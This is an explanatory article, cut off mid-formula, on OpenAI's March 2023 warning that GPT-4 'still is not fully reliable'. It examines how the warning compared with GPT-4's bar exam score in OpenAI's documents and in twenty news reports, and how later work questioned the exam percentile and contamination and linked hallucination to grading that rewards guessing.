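# OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable"

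## What OpenAI wrote about GPT-4's reliability

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. GPT-4 could take images as well as text, but at launch OpenAI offered the public only text input, through a $20-a-month subscription to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and through a programming interface for developers on a waiting list.

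OpenAI published an announcement, a product page and a technical report for GPT-4. The report gives test results and limitations but not the model's size or training data. The same file contains a system card, which describes the model's risks and the safety tests OpenAI ran. In both the announcement and the report, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable". Both also open with exam results, chiefly a score in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. A common account is that the press repeated the scores and dropped the warning. Whether that is fair depends partly on how prominent OpenAI made the warning.

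The key term in OpenAI's warning is "hallucinates". A language model hallucinates when it presents as fact a statement that is false or has no basis in its sources. ChatGPT had already given a detailed account of a Super Bowl game days before it was played, according to *What can ChatGPT maker’s new AI model GPT-4 do?*, an Associated Press story republished by the public broadcaster WHYY. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* similarly defines hallucinated content as "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources", and acknowledges in a footnote that the term may encourage people to think of the model as human. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student who guesses at a hard exam question, and argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

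### The wordings

OpenAI said at the start of the announcement's Limitations section that GPT-4 shared the limitations of earlier GPT models. "Most importantly", the company wrote, "it still is not fully reliable (it 'hallucinates' facts and makes reasoning errors)". The Limitations section of the technical report contains the same sentence.

In the introduction to the technical report, OpenAI put the warning slightly more mildly, writing that GPT-4 "is not fully reliable (e.g. can suffer from 'hallucinations')". It again wrote that GPT-4 shared its limitations with earlier GPT models, but did not single out unreliability as the most important of them. "Can suffer from" also presents hallucination as something that may happen, rather than something the model does, as "hallucinates" would. OpenAI left out reasoning errors, which are a separate failing because a model can have its facts right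 and still draw the wrong conclusion.

The shortest version is on the product page, where OpenAI listed "social biases, hallucinations, and adversarial prompts" among the known limitations it was working to address. (Adversarial prompts are inputs written to make a model misbehave.) OpenAI did not conclude there that the model is unreliable in general. Companies revise product pages, but this wording matches the copy that O'Toole (2023) sent to the American Dialect Society's mailing list on the evening of the launch, in an email titled *OpenAI announces GPT4*.

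OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable", but people who quote the warning from memory usually write "is still not fully reliable". The Associated Press also changed the word order, putting "still not fully reliable" in quotation marks. The meaning is the same, but the popular wording does not appear in OpenAI's text.

### Where the claims stand

The bar exam result is in the abstract of the technical report and in the first paragraph of the announcement. The full reliability warning is on page 10 of the technical report, in section 5. In the announcement, it appears under the fourth heading, after roughly 750 words and several charts covering the model's capabilities, how it handles images and how developers can steer its style. Earlier, under the first heading, OpenAI described GPT-4 as "more reliable, creative" than GPT-3.5 on complex tasks. Both statements can be true, since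 one compares two models and the other measures GPT-4 against what a user might need.

Both openings concede that GPT-4 is "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", in the same sentence that claims human-level performance on professional and academic tests. The announcement's first paragraph adds that the company's best results yet on factuality were "far from perfect". Willison (2023), a software developer, posted that paragraph on a blog the same day, keeping both concessions but cutting the mention of the bar exam. A lawyer or doctor who stopped after one paragraph would have known that the model had weaknesses but not that it might invent a source, because neither opening mentions hallucination.

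Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the model's limitations first. Altman's first post about the release called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited" and said it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it, as Guzman (2023) reported that afternoon in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. In the next post, Altman mentioned the bar exam and claimed that GPT-4 "hallucinates significantly less". Altman had also been telling people before the launch to expect disappointment. "Still flawed, still limited" was the bluntest language anyone at the company used that day, but also the vaguest, because "flawed" could cover almost anything.

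The Limitations sections are more useful than the openings or the posts because they include advice along with the warning. OpenAI advised users to take great care with language model output, especially where the stakes are high, and to match their precautions to the use. Its examples were human review, "grounding with additional context" (giving the model relevant material to work from), and avoiding high-stakes uses altogether. The last amounts to an admission that for some purposes no amount of checking would make the product suitable.

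The same section goes on to list specific limitations. GPT-4 had little information about events after September 2021 and did not learn from experience. It could accept obvious falsehoods from a user, write code with security holes, and make simple reasoning mistakes that seemed inconsistent with its abilities in other areas. It could also be confidently wrong, and its confidence became a less reliable sign that it was right after post-training, the later stage in which OpenAI adjusted the model largely by using human ratings of its answers.

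One of the examples comes from TruthfulQA, a public test that sets true answers beside false ones that sound likely. Asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 chose "yes", contrary to the proverb. Another question asked for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 chose Presley, the name that most often follows "Elvis". The right answer was Perkins, and GPT-4 missed the detail that ruled out Presley, whose father was not an actor.

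### The improvement beside the warning

Directly after the warning and the advice, OpenAI wrote in the announcement that GPT-4 "scores 40% higher" than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal adversarial factuality evaluations, and in the technical report that the gain was 19 percentage points. A factuality evaluation measures how often a model's answers agree with reference answers that people have judged correct, and "adversarial" means that OpenAI chose the questions to be hard. Neither passage gives GPT-4's actual score, which a reader would need to judge how unreliable the model was.

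The two figures together allow an estimate. OpenAI described the tests in nearly identical words and compared the same two models, so they are probably the same test. The 40% must then be a relative gain, since a gain of 40 points would contradict the 19. The product page supports that reading: there OpenAI called GPT-4 "40% more likely to produce factual responses". If s is GPT-3.5's score, a relative gain of 40% equals 0.4 × s, and this has to come to 19 points:

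0.4 × s = 19, so s = 47.5

GPT-3.5 would have scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%. These scores are inferred and sensitive to rounding. If OpenAI rounded to the nearest ten, the true relative gain could be from 35% to 45%, which puts GPT-4 between roughly 61% and 73%. Rounding in the 19-point figure widens that range by another point or two at each end. The test also covers nine subjects, including history, mathematics, code and business. If OpenAI calculated a percentage gain for each subject and then averaged the nine, this calculation holds only approximately.

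Readers can roughly check the estimated range against a chart in the technical report, which shows accuracy by subject for GPT-4 and three earlier versions of ChatGPT. The highest labelled mark on the chart's scale is 80%, so any score in that range would fit, but a nearly perfect score would not. The bars have no printed values, so readers have to judge their heights by eye.

On the central estimate, about one in three of GPT-4's answers disagreed with the reference answer, compared with slightly more than one in two of GPT-3.5's. That is a large improvement, but GPT-4 was still far from reliable enough to leave unsupervised. The phrase "scores 40% higher" describes the improvement but omits how often GPT-4 still disagreed with the reference answer.

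The one in three comes from questions designed to be hard, so it doesn't measure GPT-4's error rate in ordinary use. The system card suggests how OpenAI found these questions. To measure false statements about the world, OpenAI collected real-world material that had been flagged as not factual, reviewed it and, where possible, wrote a factual version to compare answers against. This is probably the same evaluation under another name, since the gain was again 19 points. If the flagged material came mostly from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, the test leaned towards questions that the older model had already failed. That would lower GPT-3.5's score and make GPT-4's gain look larger. It would also mean that both models did better on the questions people usually ask.

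The product page describes GPT-4 as "40% more likely to produce factual responses" on internal evaluations but omits that those evaluations were adversarial, so the figure sounds like a claim about responses in general. A week after the launch, Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) contrasted the claim with a finding by NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites, that GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to spread misinformation when prompted. The two findings are compatible. OpenAI scored the model's answers to factual questions, while NewsGuard tested what it would produce when someone steered it towards a falsehood. A model with stronger writing skills may do better on the first test and worse on the second.

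### The system card on hallucination and trust

OpenAI discussed hallucination most fully in GPT-4's system card, where it distinguished two kinds. In an open-domain hallucination, the model confidently states something false about the world, without reference to any particular text. In a closed-domain hallucination, the model is told to use only a given text but adds something the text does not contain, such as including a fact in a summary that isn't in the original article. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

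The larger gain is consistent with the advice to ground the model in additional context, but the two numbers come from different tests and do not show that grounding makes GPT-4 reliable. The closed-domain measurement also has a weakness, because OpenAI used human evaluators for only part of it and used GPT-4 itself to classify the answers for the rest.

GPT-4 also helped produce the training material. OpenAI had the model answer a prompt, list the hallucinations in its answer, rewrite the answer without them and check the new version for hallucinations. If GPT-4 found none, OpenAI used the original and the rewrite as a pair of examples to teach a second model which kind of answer to reward. If it found any, the process was repeated, up to five times. This procedure would not remove a hallucination that GPT-4 could not recognise.

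OpenAI then argued that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". When a model does well on subjects users know, they come to trust it on subjects where they cannot spot a mistake. OpenAI calls the result overreliance.

The argument depends on how fast trust grows compared with how fast errors fall. In the estimated scores above, wrong answers fell from 52.5% to 33.5%. If users of the older model accepted one answer in five without checking, they would accept between ten and eleven wrong answers for every hundred the model gave. If the better model's record led people to accept two in five unchecked, that number would rise to about thirteen. The break-even point is a little under one in three. The one-in-five and two-in-five shares are invented. OpenAI gave no measurement of how many answers go unchecked, and wrote only that the danger "can" grow. But the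 mechanism is plausible, and it needs only a modest change in users' habits.

In a passage on overreliance, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 made things up and stuck to its mistakes more convincingly than its predecessors did, partly because of its authoritative tone and partly because the false details often appeared among accurate ones. The company's defences included documentation, such as the reliability warning, and cautious phrasing in the model's answers. OpenAI had doubts about the cautious phrasing because some of its early studies suggested that users may come to trust a model because it sounds careful, and may stop noticing its caveats over time. It therefore asked developers who built products on GPT-4 to give their users detailed documentation of its limitations and to tell them to evaluate its output critically.

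## How news organisations reported the launch

The claim that the press repeated GPT-4's exam scores and dropped the warning combines three charges. The most serious is that articles never mentioned that GPT-4 makes things up. A milder charge is that articles put the warning below the scores, where fewer people will reach it. The third is that headlines mentioned only the scores, which can be true even when the article quotes the warning in full.

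Twenty articles from around the launch are relevant to these charges. They were hand-picked, several because their headlines were about exams, so they cannot be used to estimate rates for the press as a whole. Some reached more than one outlet's audience, because other outlets republished the reports by the Associated Press, CNN, Reuters, Agence France-Presse, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

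Larger studies of ChatGPT coverage did not measure whether articles reported OpenAI's warning. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) analyses word frequency and sentiment in headlines from November 2022 to March 2023, which do not show what the articles contained. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) sorts a large body of articles by topic and tone, and reports a more reserved tone in coverage of regulation and security, but an article's tone does not show whether it mentioned the warning. Yadlin (2024) analysed the narratives in coverage of ChatGPT and found that journalists associated its use for political information with propaganda and polarisation. Columbia Journalism Review, which interviewed journalists and academics and gathered data on the volume of coverage, listed a number of hyperbolic headlines. Not all of them were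 favourable to the technology, and one had the "Godfather of AI" warning that AI could kill humans.

### Hallucination near the top

The Associated Press explainer that WHYY republished is the clearest counterexample to the common account of the launch coverage. The agency reported in the second sentence that GPT-4 still "hallucinates" facts and makes reasoning errors. It later quoted part of the reliability warning, OpenAI's advice to take "great care", and a computer scientist who cautioned against being misled by the model's fluency. It gave no exam scores.

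The Associated Press left out the scores but reported OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" without adding that OpenAI had limited it to professional and academic benchmarks, which broadened the claim. It also described a demonstration in which GPT-4 found "the proper income tax deduction", which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not work out unaided. If Brockman could not work it out, the demonstration alone gave viewers little reason to trust the answer. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, described a similar demonstration for Fortune and admitted not having double-checked the answer.

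Other outlets also put hallucination first. Scientific American's *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do* mentions hallucination in the opening paragraph and the exams only in the sixth. It includes an example from Jonathan May, a researcher at the University of Southern California, who asked GPT-4 about itself. GPT-4 replied that there was no such thing as GPT-4 and that it was GPT-3. Scientific American's podcast, however, covered the bar exam result before hallucination. BBC Science Focus' *OpenAI unveils GPT-4, a major ChatGPT upgrade that can process images* (2023) has the warning directly under the headline and includes no exam scores.

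PC Gamer, a games site, gave the fullest account of hallucination. Its article, *New ChatGPT bot is out, promises to hallucinate less*, draws mainly on the system card, including OpenAI's argument about overreliance. However, PC Gamer misread "closed-domain" as referring to questions on a limited subject, rather than tasks confined to a given text. A reader could therefore have concluded that GPT-4 was safer on narrow topics, which OpenAI had not shown.

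Some reporters put the scores and the warning together near the top of their articles. Axios wrote in the second sentence of *When "scary good" AI gets even better* that systems that can "ace standardized tests" are also "disturbingly prone to errors, bias and hallucinations". It added that Brockman worried that people would trust a more accurate model too much and check it less. Guzman, writing for Fortune under a headline that called GPT-4 "still limited", mentioned the exam scores in one sentence and hallucination in the next.

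The New York Times tested the model instead of relying on OpenAI's description. The Irish Times republished its feature as *Ten ways ChatGPT-4 is impressive if still flawed*, with a warning under the title that the system "still makes things up". Standardised tests are eighth on the list and hallucination is last. The New York Times reported that when asked for websites about the latest cancer research, GPT-4 sometimes gave addresses that did not exist. That example is more useful than OpenAI's general warning because readers can see from it which kind of answer to check.

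### Scores first, warning later

CNN's first report, which WRAL TechWire republished, fits the criticism that news stories placed the warning late. Standardised tests appear in the second of its twelve paragraphs and the bar exam in the third. Hallucinations appear in the seventh, as a problem with chatbots in general, and the advice to take "great care" appears in the tenth.

CNN used the sentences before and after the reliability warning in OpenAI's announcement but left out the warning itself. It instead quoted chief executive Sam Altman's vaguer "still flawed, still limited". The reporter had evidently read that part of the announcement and preferred Altman's words.

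CNN's follow-up delayed the warning further. In *5 jaw-dropping things GPT-4 can do that ChatGPT couldn’t*, Kelly mentioned exams in the first sentence and gave them their own section, but left reasoning errors and OpenAI's advice to take "great care" until a closing section, "A work in progress". The article does not use the word "hallucination", and the nearest equivalent is a comment from an analyst at the research firm Gartner that such models "can produce inaccurate information from time to time". Earlier, Kelly quoted the head of a legal chatbot company who planned to use GPT-4 to generate "one click lawsuits" and said it did the job extremely well. Legal work is a high-stakes use, so OpenAI's advice would have been more helpful next to that quotation than at the end.

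In *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, published by the news site Semafor, Capelouto (2023) mentioned the bar exam in the second paragraph and hallucinations about halfway through. In *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, published the next day, Capelouto (2023) left hallucinations to the final paragraph. Both articles are short, so readers did not have to go far to find the warning. The second article also reported weak results, including 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams, which American students take at the end of high-school courses. It was therefore not just a list of successes, although a low English score does not warn readers about invented facts.

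Two articles that lead with GPT-4's exam results contain more of the warning than CNN's reports do. *Users ‘create games in seconds’ as OpenAI’s new GPT gets top marks* (2023), from the British broadcaster LBC, begins with the bar exam, but its eleventh paragraph describes hallucination as one of the most serious limitations. It then quotes the whole "great care" sentence, including OpenAI's suggestion to avoid high-stakes uses altogether. *GPT-4 Is Acing Almost Every Higher-Learning Exam*, from the lifestyle site InsideHook, quotes the reliability warning in full, along with the sentences around it. None of the other nineteen articles does so.

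A Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler, republished by Gulf News, opened with a test Fowler had run, which gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 ten sample logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. GPT-4 got nine right and GPT-3.5 got six. The column gave half a sentence to the warning that GPT-4 "still has a problem with randomly making up information" and the other half to OpenAI's claimed improvement. Fowler also saw the problem directly when GPT-4, asked to imitate the column's style, added facts that were not in the instructions.

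Fifteen of the twenty articles report results on named exams, and eleven of those give the results before mentioning hallucination or unreliability. Guzman, Kahn and Axios mention the problem within a sentence or a paragraph of the results, while the other eight articles take longer to mention it.

### Reports that left the warning out

Two of the twenty articles mention neither hallucination nor OpenAI's advice to take great care. One of them, *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023), from the high-performance computing trade site insideHPC, mostly quotes or closely paraphrases the announcement. It includes OpenAI's concessions that GPT-4 was less capable than people in many real situations and that its factuality was "far from perfect", but a reader would not have learned from either that the model invents facts.

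The other is *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, from the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine. It reported on a paper by the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, who had tested GPT-4 on the bar exam with the legal software company Casetext. The article was not about OpenAI's announcement, so it dropped nothing from it. It included the researchers' remark that the output was "not completely free of errors", and reported that GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, so readers could work out that the model had missed about one in four.

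Even so, the omission matters more here than at insideHPC because, as Fowler reported, Casetext had decided to sell a GPT-4 tool to lawyers. A lawyer would not have learned from exam mistakes about the separate danger that a chatbot might invent a source.

Reuters nearly omitted the warning. Its article *ChatGPT maker starts release of powerful AI known as GPT-4* (2023) describes hallucinations as "a challenge for many AI programs" but never confirms that GPT-4 still had them. That sentence directly follows OpenAI's claim of better factuality scores, so a reader could easily have thought the problem was solved. Agence France-Presse's report, which NDTV published as *More Creative, Still Flawed*, gave a similar impression because its section headed "Less 'hallucinations'" mentions only the improvement. Both agencies did quote Altman's admission that the model was flawed.

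The table compares twelve of the articles.

| Article | Headline stresses | First exam result | First mention of hallucination or unreliability | OpenAI's reliability warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHYY (Associated Press) | What GPT-4 can do | None | Second sentence | Quoted in part |
| Scientific American | What GPT-4 can do | Sixth paragraph | First paragraph | Not quoted |
| Guzman (Fortune) | Limitations | Second paragraph | Headline | Not quoted |
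| Axios | "Scary good" AI improving | Second sentence | Second sentence | Not quoted |
| The Irish Times (New York Times) | Strengths and flaws | Eighth of ten items | Headline | Not quoted |
| Kelly (CNN) | "Jaw-dropping" abilities | First sentence | Closing section | Not quoted |
| Reuters | Release of a powerful AI | Fifth paragraph | Eighth paragraph | Not quoted |
| Capelouto (exam results) | Exam scores | Headline | Last paragraph | Not quoted |
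| LBC | Quick games and the bar exam | Headline | Eleventh paragraph | Paraphrased |
| InsideHook | Exam scores | Headline | Sixth paragraph | Quoted in full |
| ABA Journal | Bar exam | Headline | Only errors in exam answers | Absent |
| insideHPC | Bar exam | Headline | Only "far from perfect" | Absent |

### How the wording changed

Reporters quoted the reliability warning twice in the twenty articles, once in full and once in part. Eight articles quoted at least the words "great care", and five quoted Altman calling the model flawed. Reporters therefore quoted the general caution more often than the sentence that explained it.

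The Associated Press's partial quotation may also have helped spread the common misquotation "is still not fully reliable". The agency opened its quotation marks after "is", so anyone who copied the sentence without them would have produced that version. Others could have arrived at it without seeing the report, because it is the more natural word order in English.

Paraphrases changed the warning's content as well as its order. Publishers Weekly wrote that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable" and "hallucinates" facts "with great confidence", which leaves out reasoning errors and adds a point that OpenAI made elsewhere. Kahn wrote that the model "isn't entirely reliable". The Fix, which covers the media industry, quoted the milder sentence from the introduction to the technical report. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Releases GPT-4* attributes some reasoning errors to the model's lack of knowledge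 after September 2021, although OpenAI had listed the two as separate limitations.

Two outlets stretched the meaning of "hallucination". Agence France-Presse applied the word to lies and insults, and BBC Science Focus applied it to invented facts and offensive answers. The distinction matters because OpenAI was warning about plausible false statements, which are harder to spot than insults.

### Headlines

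Five of the twenty articles have exam results in their headlines: those from LBC, InsideHook, the ABA Journal and insideHPC, and Capelouto's second report. Three of the five mention hallucination further down, so the launch-day headlines alone would make the coverage look more careless than it was. People who read only the headlines would still have missed the warning.

Headlines about GPT-4's exam results did not always praise the model. Patrice (2023), in *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections Of The Uniform Bar Exam*, asked whether the result showed that the bar exam was a bad test. Koetsier's Forbes story, *GPT-4 beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar*, was more enthusiastic, but its title was less exact because most people sitting the exam are not yet lawyers. The story also listed writing among the fields in which GPT-4 ranked near the top, despite the English results that Capelouto reported.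 Koetsier did mention using ChatGPT for research only with "appropriate sanity-checking".

Headlines are a poor guide to what a reporter thought important, because someone else often writes them. The Star in Malaysia ran the Reuters story under the headline *Microsoft-backed OpenAI starts release of powerful AI known as GPT-4* (2023), while ARY News in Pakistan replaced "Microsoft" with "ChatGPT" in its headline. NDTV states that its staff edited only the headline of the Agence France-Presse report, where they put "Still Flawed", giving the limitations more prominence than the agency's text did.

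### Did reporters just follow OpenAI?

One defence of the press is that reporters followed the order of OpenAI's announcement, which mentioned the bar exam at the start and gave the warning much further down. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, a later study, supports part of this defence. It notes that OpenAI displayed the bar exam score prominently on several pages, and suggests that the score perhaps received more publicity than any of GPT-4's other abilities.

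The influence of that order is clearest in the trade press. Search Engine Journal went through the announcement almost heading by heading, from capabilities to images to steering the model's style, and paraphrased the warning when it reached Limitations. insideHPC followed the same order but stopped after the section on images, two headings before the warning. It seems to have omitted the warning because it stopped early rather than to hide bad news.

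Coverage also depended on which OpenAI page reporters used. Both of Capelouto's articles use the product page's short list of limitations, so neither calls the model unreliable. Digital Trends also used that page's figures, but changed "40% more likely to produce factual responses" to 40% more likely to generate "desired information", which removes the reference to factual accuracy.

The defence is weaker for CNN, which quoted the sentences on either side of the warning. Reporters also did not have to follow OpenAI's order of presentation. The Associated Press and Scientific American had access to the same documents and put hallucination at the top. This was possible even on a tight deadline, as Guzman's article, with the limitations in its headline, appeared at 5:05 p.m. New York time on the day of the launch.

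## What the exam scores could show about reliability

Whether the exam scores weaken the reliability warning depends on what the exams measured. The bar exam is the best one to look at because OpenAI featured it most prominently and another researcher has since rerun half of it.

### How GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400

The Uniform Bar Exam is a two-day test that many American states use to license lawyers. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are worth 200 points, its six essays 120 and its two performance tests 80, for a total of 400. In the performance tests, candidates complete a legal task using a supplied file of facts and law. States set their own pass marks, from 260 to 273.

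Outside collaborators ran the bar exam for OpenAI and described their method in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). Two of the paper's four authors came from Casetext, which stood to gain from a good score because it was selling its GPT-4 tool to lawyers.

For the multiple-choice section, the team used an official practice exam and averaged several runs. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly, which is worth 157 points. For the written sections, the team used questions from the July 2022 exam and gave GPT-4 one part of each question at a time. A law professor and a practising attorney on the team agreed on grades by comparing the output with "representative good answers" that state bars publish. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests, where 4 is generally a pass. That added 84 and 56 points, for a total of 297. OpenAI's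 figure of 298 includes one more point for multiple choice.

The written points are rougher than the multiple-choice points. They match a simple proportion, since 4.2 is 70% of 6, and 84 and 56 are 70% of 120 and 80. The real examiners instead rescale written grades to the spread of multiple-choice scores, so that a given number of points means about the same in both halves of the exam.

The performance tests come closest to testing for hallucination. Candidates must rely only on the law in the file, even where it contradicts real law, so a model that brings in outside cases makes something like the closed-domain error that OpenAI described in the system card. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this and were surprised that it largely kept to the file, but two tasks are too few to establish an error rate. They also warned that GPT-4 "may still hallucinate sources" and recommended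 keeping a person involved in any legal use.

### The top 10%

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so GPT-4's rank depends on who is in the group. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, tried to trace the source of OpenAI's bar exam percentile. OpenAI had cited score distributions for its other exams but not for the bar exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. Katz and colleagues mentioned the percentile only in a footnote to their March 2023 draft, which cited an online chart.

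The chart comes from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois and puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of repeat candidates passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. GPT-4 therefore ranked high partly because it was compared with a weak group of candidates.

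Martínez compared the same score with three other groups. The first was everyone who took the July exam in Illinois, for which the latest available chart was from 2018. The second was first-time candidates nationally. There was no chart for them, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve, took the average from official data and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. The third was people who had qualified, whose scores Martínez estimated by removing everyone below 270, the most common pass mark.

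| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | About 90th | About 95th | About 69th |
| Illinois, July | About 68th | About 86th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 79th | About 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th or 48th | About 69th | About 15th |

The paper places GPT-4's whole-exam score at the 48th percentile of candidates who passed in its abstract, but at the 45th in its results. The 45th fits the method better. Under the paper's assumptions, about 30% of first-time candidates fail by scoring below 270, and 62% score below GPT-4. So out of every 100 candidates, about 70 pass, and 32 of those 70, or about 46%, score below GPT-4.

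The fairest row to use depends on the claim being checked. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring a comparison with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. OpenAI wrote "test takers", so the July or first-time figures check its claim more directly. Ranks among people who passed are also less informative than they seem, because candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark.

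Martínez also questioned the written grades. Official graders train, follow a detailed guide for each question and practise on a shared set of 30 essays until their grades agree. Katz and colleagues reported no such guide or training, and nobody knows what grades the "good answers" received. They did show samples to other lawyers, who rated them at least as favourably. But a small grading error would matter. If GPT-4 deserved nine fewer points for its written work, its rank on those sections would fall from about the 48th percentile to the 31st among July candidates.

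None of this puts the pass in doubt. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the most common pass mark, and when Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original result. The replication covered only multiple choice, although Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reported that Martínez had replicated the full score of 297.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set later students back. They agreed that any conversion was difficult without published score distributions. Neither reason addresses the strongest objection, which concerns repeat candidates.

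### A high rank with frequent errors

The day after the launch, Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had scored "a 75 percent on the bar exam", compared with an average of 68%, and placed in the 90th percentile. The two percentages cover only the multiple-choice section, where Katz and colleagues reported 75.7% for GPT-4 and 68.0% for people. The mistake is easy to miss because GPT-4's total score, 297 out of 400, is about 74%. Daily Journal's *GPT-4 AI model passes Uniform Bar Exam, researchers say* (2023) described the comparison correctly and added that GPT-4 "barely passed the essay portion".

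On 200 questions, those percentages mean that GPT-4 missed about 49 and the average candidate about 64. That lead put GPT-4 at about the 86th percentile for multiple choice on the July chart. A candidate can miss many questions on a hard exam and still beat most others, because most people miss many. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a more extreme example. GPT-4 earned 87 of 150 points, or 58%, on the semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, which put it at the 99th percentile or above.

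Martínez's estimates lower GPT-4's percentile from the 90th to about the 45th by changing the comparison group, but GPT-4's answers, and therefore its errors, stay the same. A lawyer deciding whether to check GPT-4's work needs to know how often it is wrong and on which subjects, which a percentile does not show.

GPT-4's accuracy varied widely by subject. Katz and colleagues found that it got 88.1% of contracts questions right but only 61.1% of civil procedure questions. On torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, it got 64.9% right, below the human average of 71%. In roughly 15% of the torts answers, GPT-4 ranked the correct option last of the four, so a user who also asked for its second and third choices would still not have found the right one.

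GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the questions right when Martínez simply asked for an answer, and 79.5% when the prompt included instructions about the exam and several worked examples. Most people don't write prompts with worked examples, so the lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would have seen.

Even for the right subject and prompt, an error rate on a multiple-choice test would not measure how often GPT-4 hallucinates. The examiners write all the answers, including the wrong ones, so GPT-4 could choose a wrong answer but could not invent a case or a quotation.

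### Weak results and questions seen in training

GPT-4's results were uneven across exams. It scored 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams, no better than GPT-3.5. That score placed it between the 14th and 44th percentiles in language and between the 8th and 22nd in literature. On Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, OpenAI estimated GPT-4's rating at 392, below the 5th percentile, even after giving it ten attempts at each problem. On Leetcode, a collection of programming exercises, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones. A user who assumed from its bar exam result that GPT-4 would do as well at other demanding work would often have been wrong.

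A high score can also mislead if the model has already seen the questions, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen "a minority of the problems" during training. To find them, it took up to three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searched the training text for an exact match, ignoring spaces and symbols. It then rescored each exam without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

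OpenAI found that none of the bar exam questions, 39% of the LSAT questions and 73% of the Advanced Placement US History questions were in GPT-4's training data. This overlap did not reliably raise scores. GPT-4's LSAT score rose from 163 to 169 when those questions were excluded, and it did badly on the literature exam even though 92% of the questions were in its training data. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall, but acknowledged that its method could miss questions that differed slightly from the training text.

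Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), published within a week of the launch, that searching the training data for exact matches would miss a question whose names or numbers had changed. They tested GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and found that it could regularly solve easy ones published before its training data ended in September 2021, but none of those published soon after. That pattern suggests GPT-4 had memorised the older problems, although OpenAI had reported no contamination on that test. They also objected to using professional exams as a measure of ability, because a lawyer's job does not consist of answering bar exam questions.

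The contamination criticism is stronger for programming than for the bar exam. Katz and colleagues used written questions from the July 2022 exam, ten months after most of GPT-4's training data ended. The multiple-choice questions are more open to this criticism, because the examiners had released the practice exam by 2021 and people may have paraphrased its questions when discussing them.

### Why grading can reward guessing

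Another weakness of the bar exam as a test of reliability is that its multiple-choice section counts only correct answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading language models this way helps explain why they hallucinate.

Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns the initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model with only this initial training will invent at least about 20% of birthdays when asked. Models seldom make mistakes about facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday.

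The second part explains why later training does not remove the problem. A model could learn to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for that answer. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score it below an answer containing a hallucination.

Suppose that a model faces 100 questions and is 25% confident in its best answer to each, about the same as picking blindly from four options. If that confidence is accurate and each correct answer earns one point, it can expect:

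100 × 0.25 = 25 points

Answering "I don't know" every time would earn 0. The guessing model looks better on a leaderboard, although it has given 75 wrong answers and the other model none. If each wrong answer instead costs one point, the expected result from guessing is:

25 − 75 = −50 points

Now "I don't know" is the better choice. More generally, if a model is right with probability p and an error costs k points, answering pays when:

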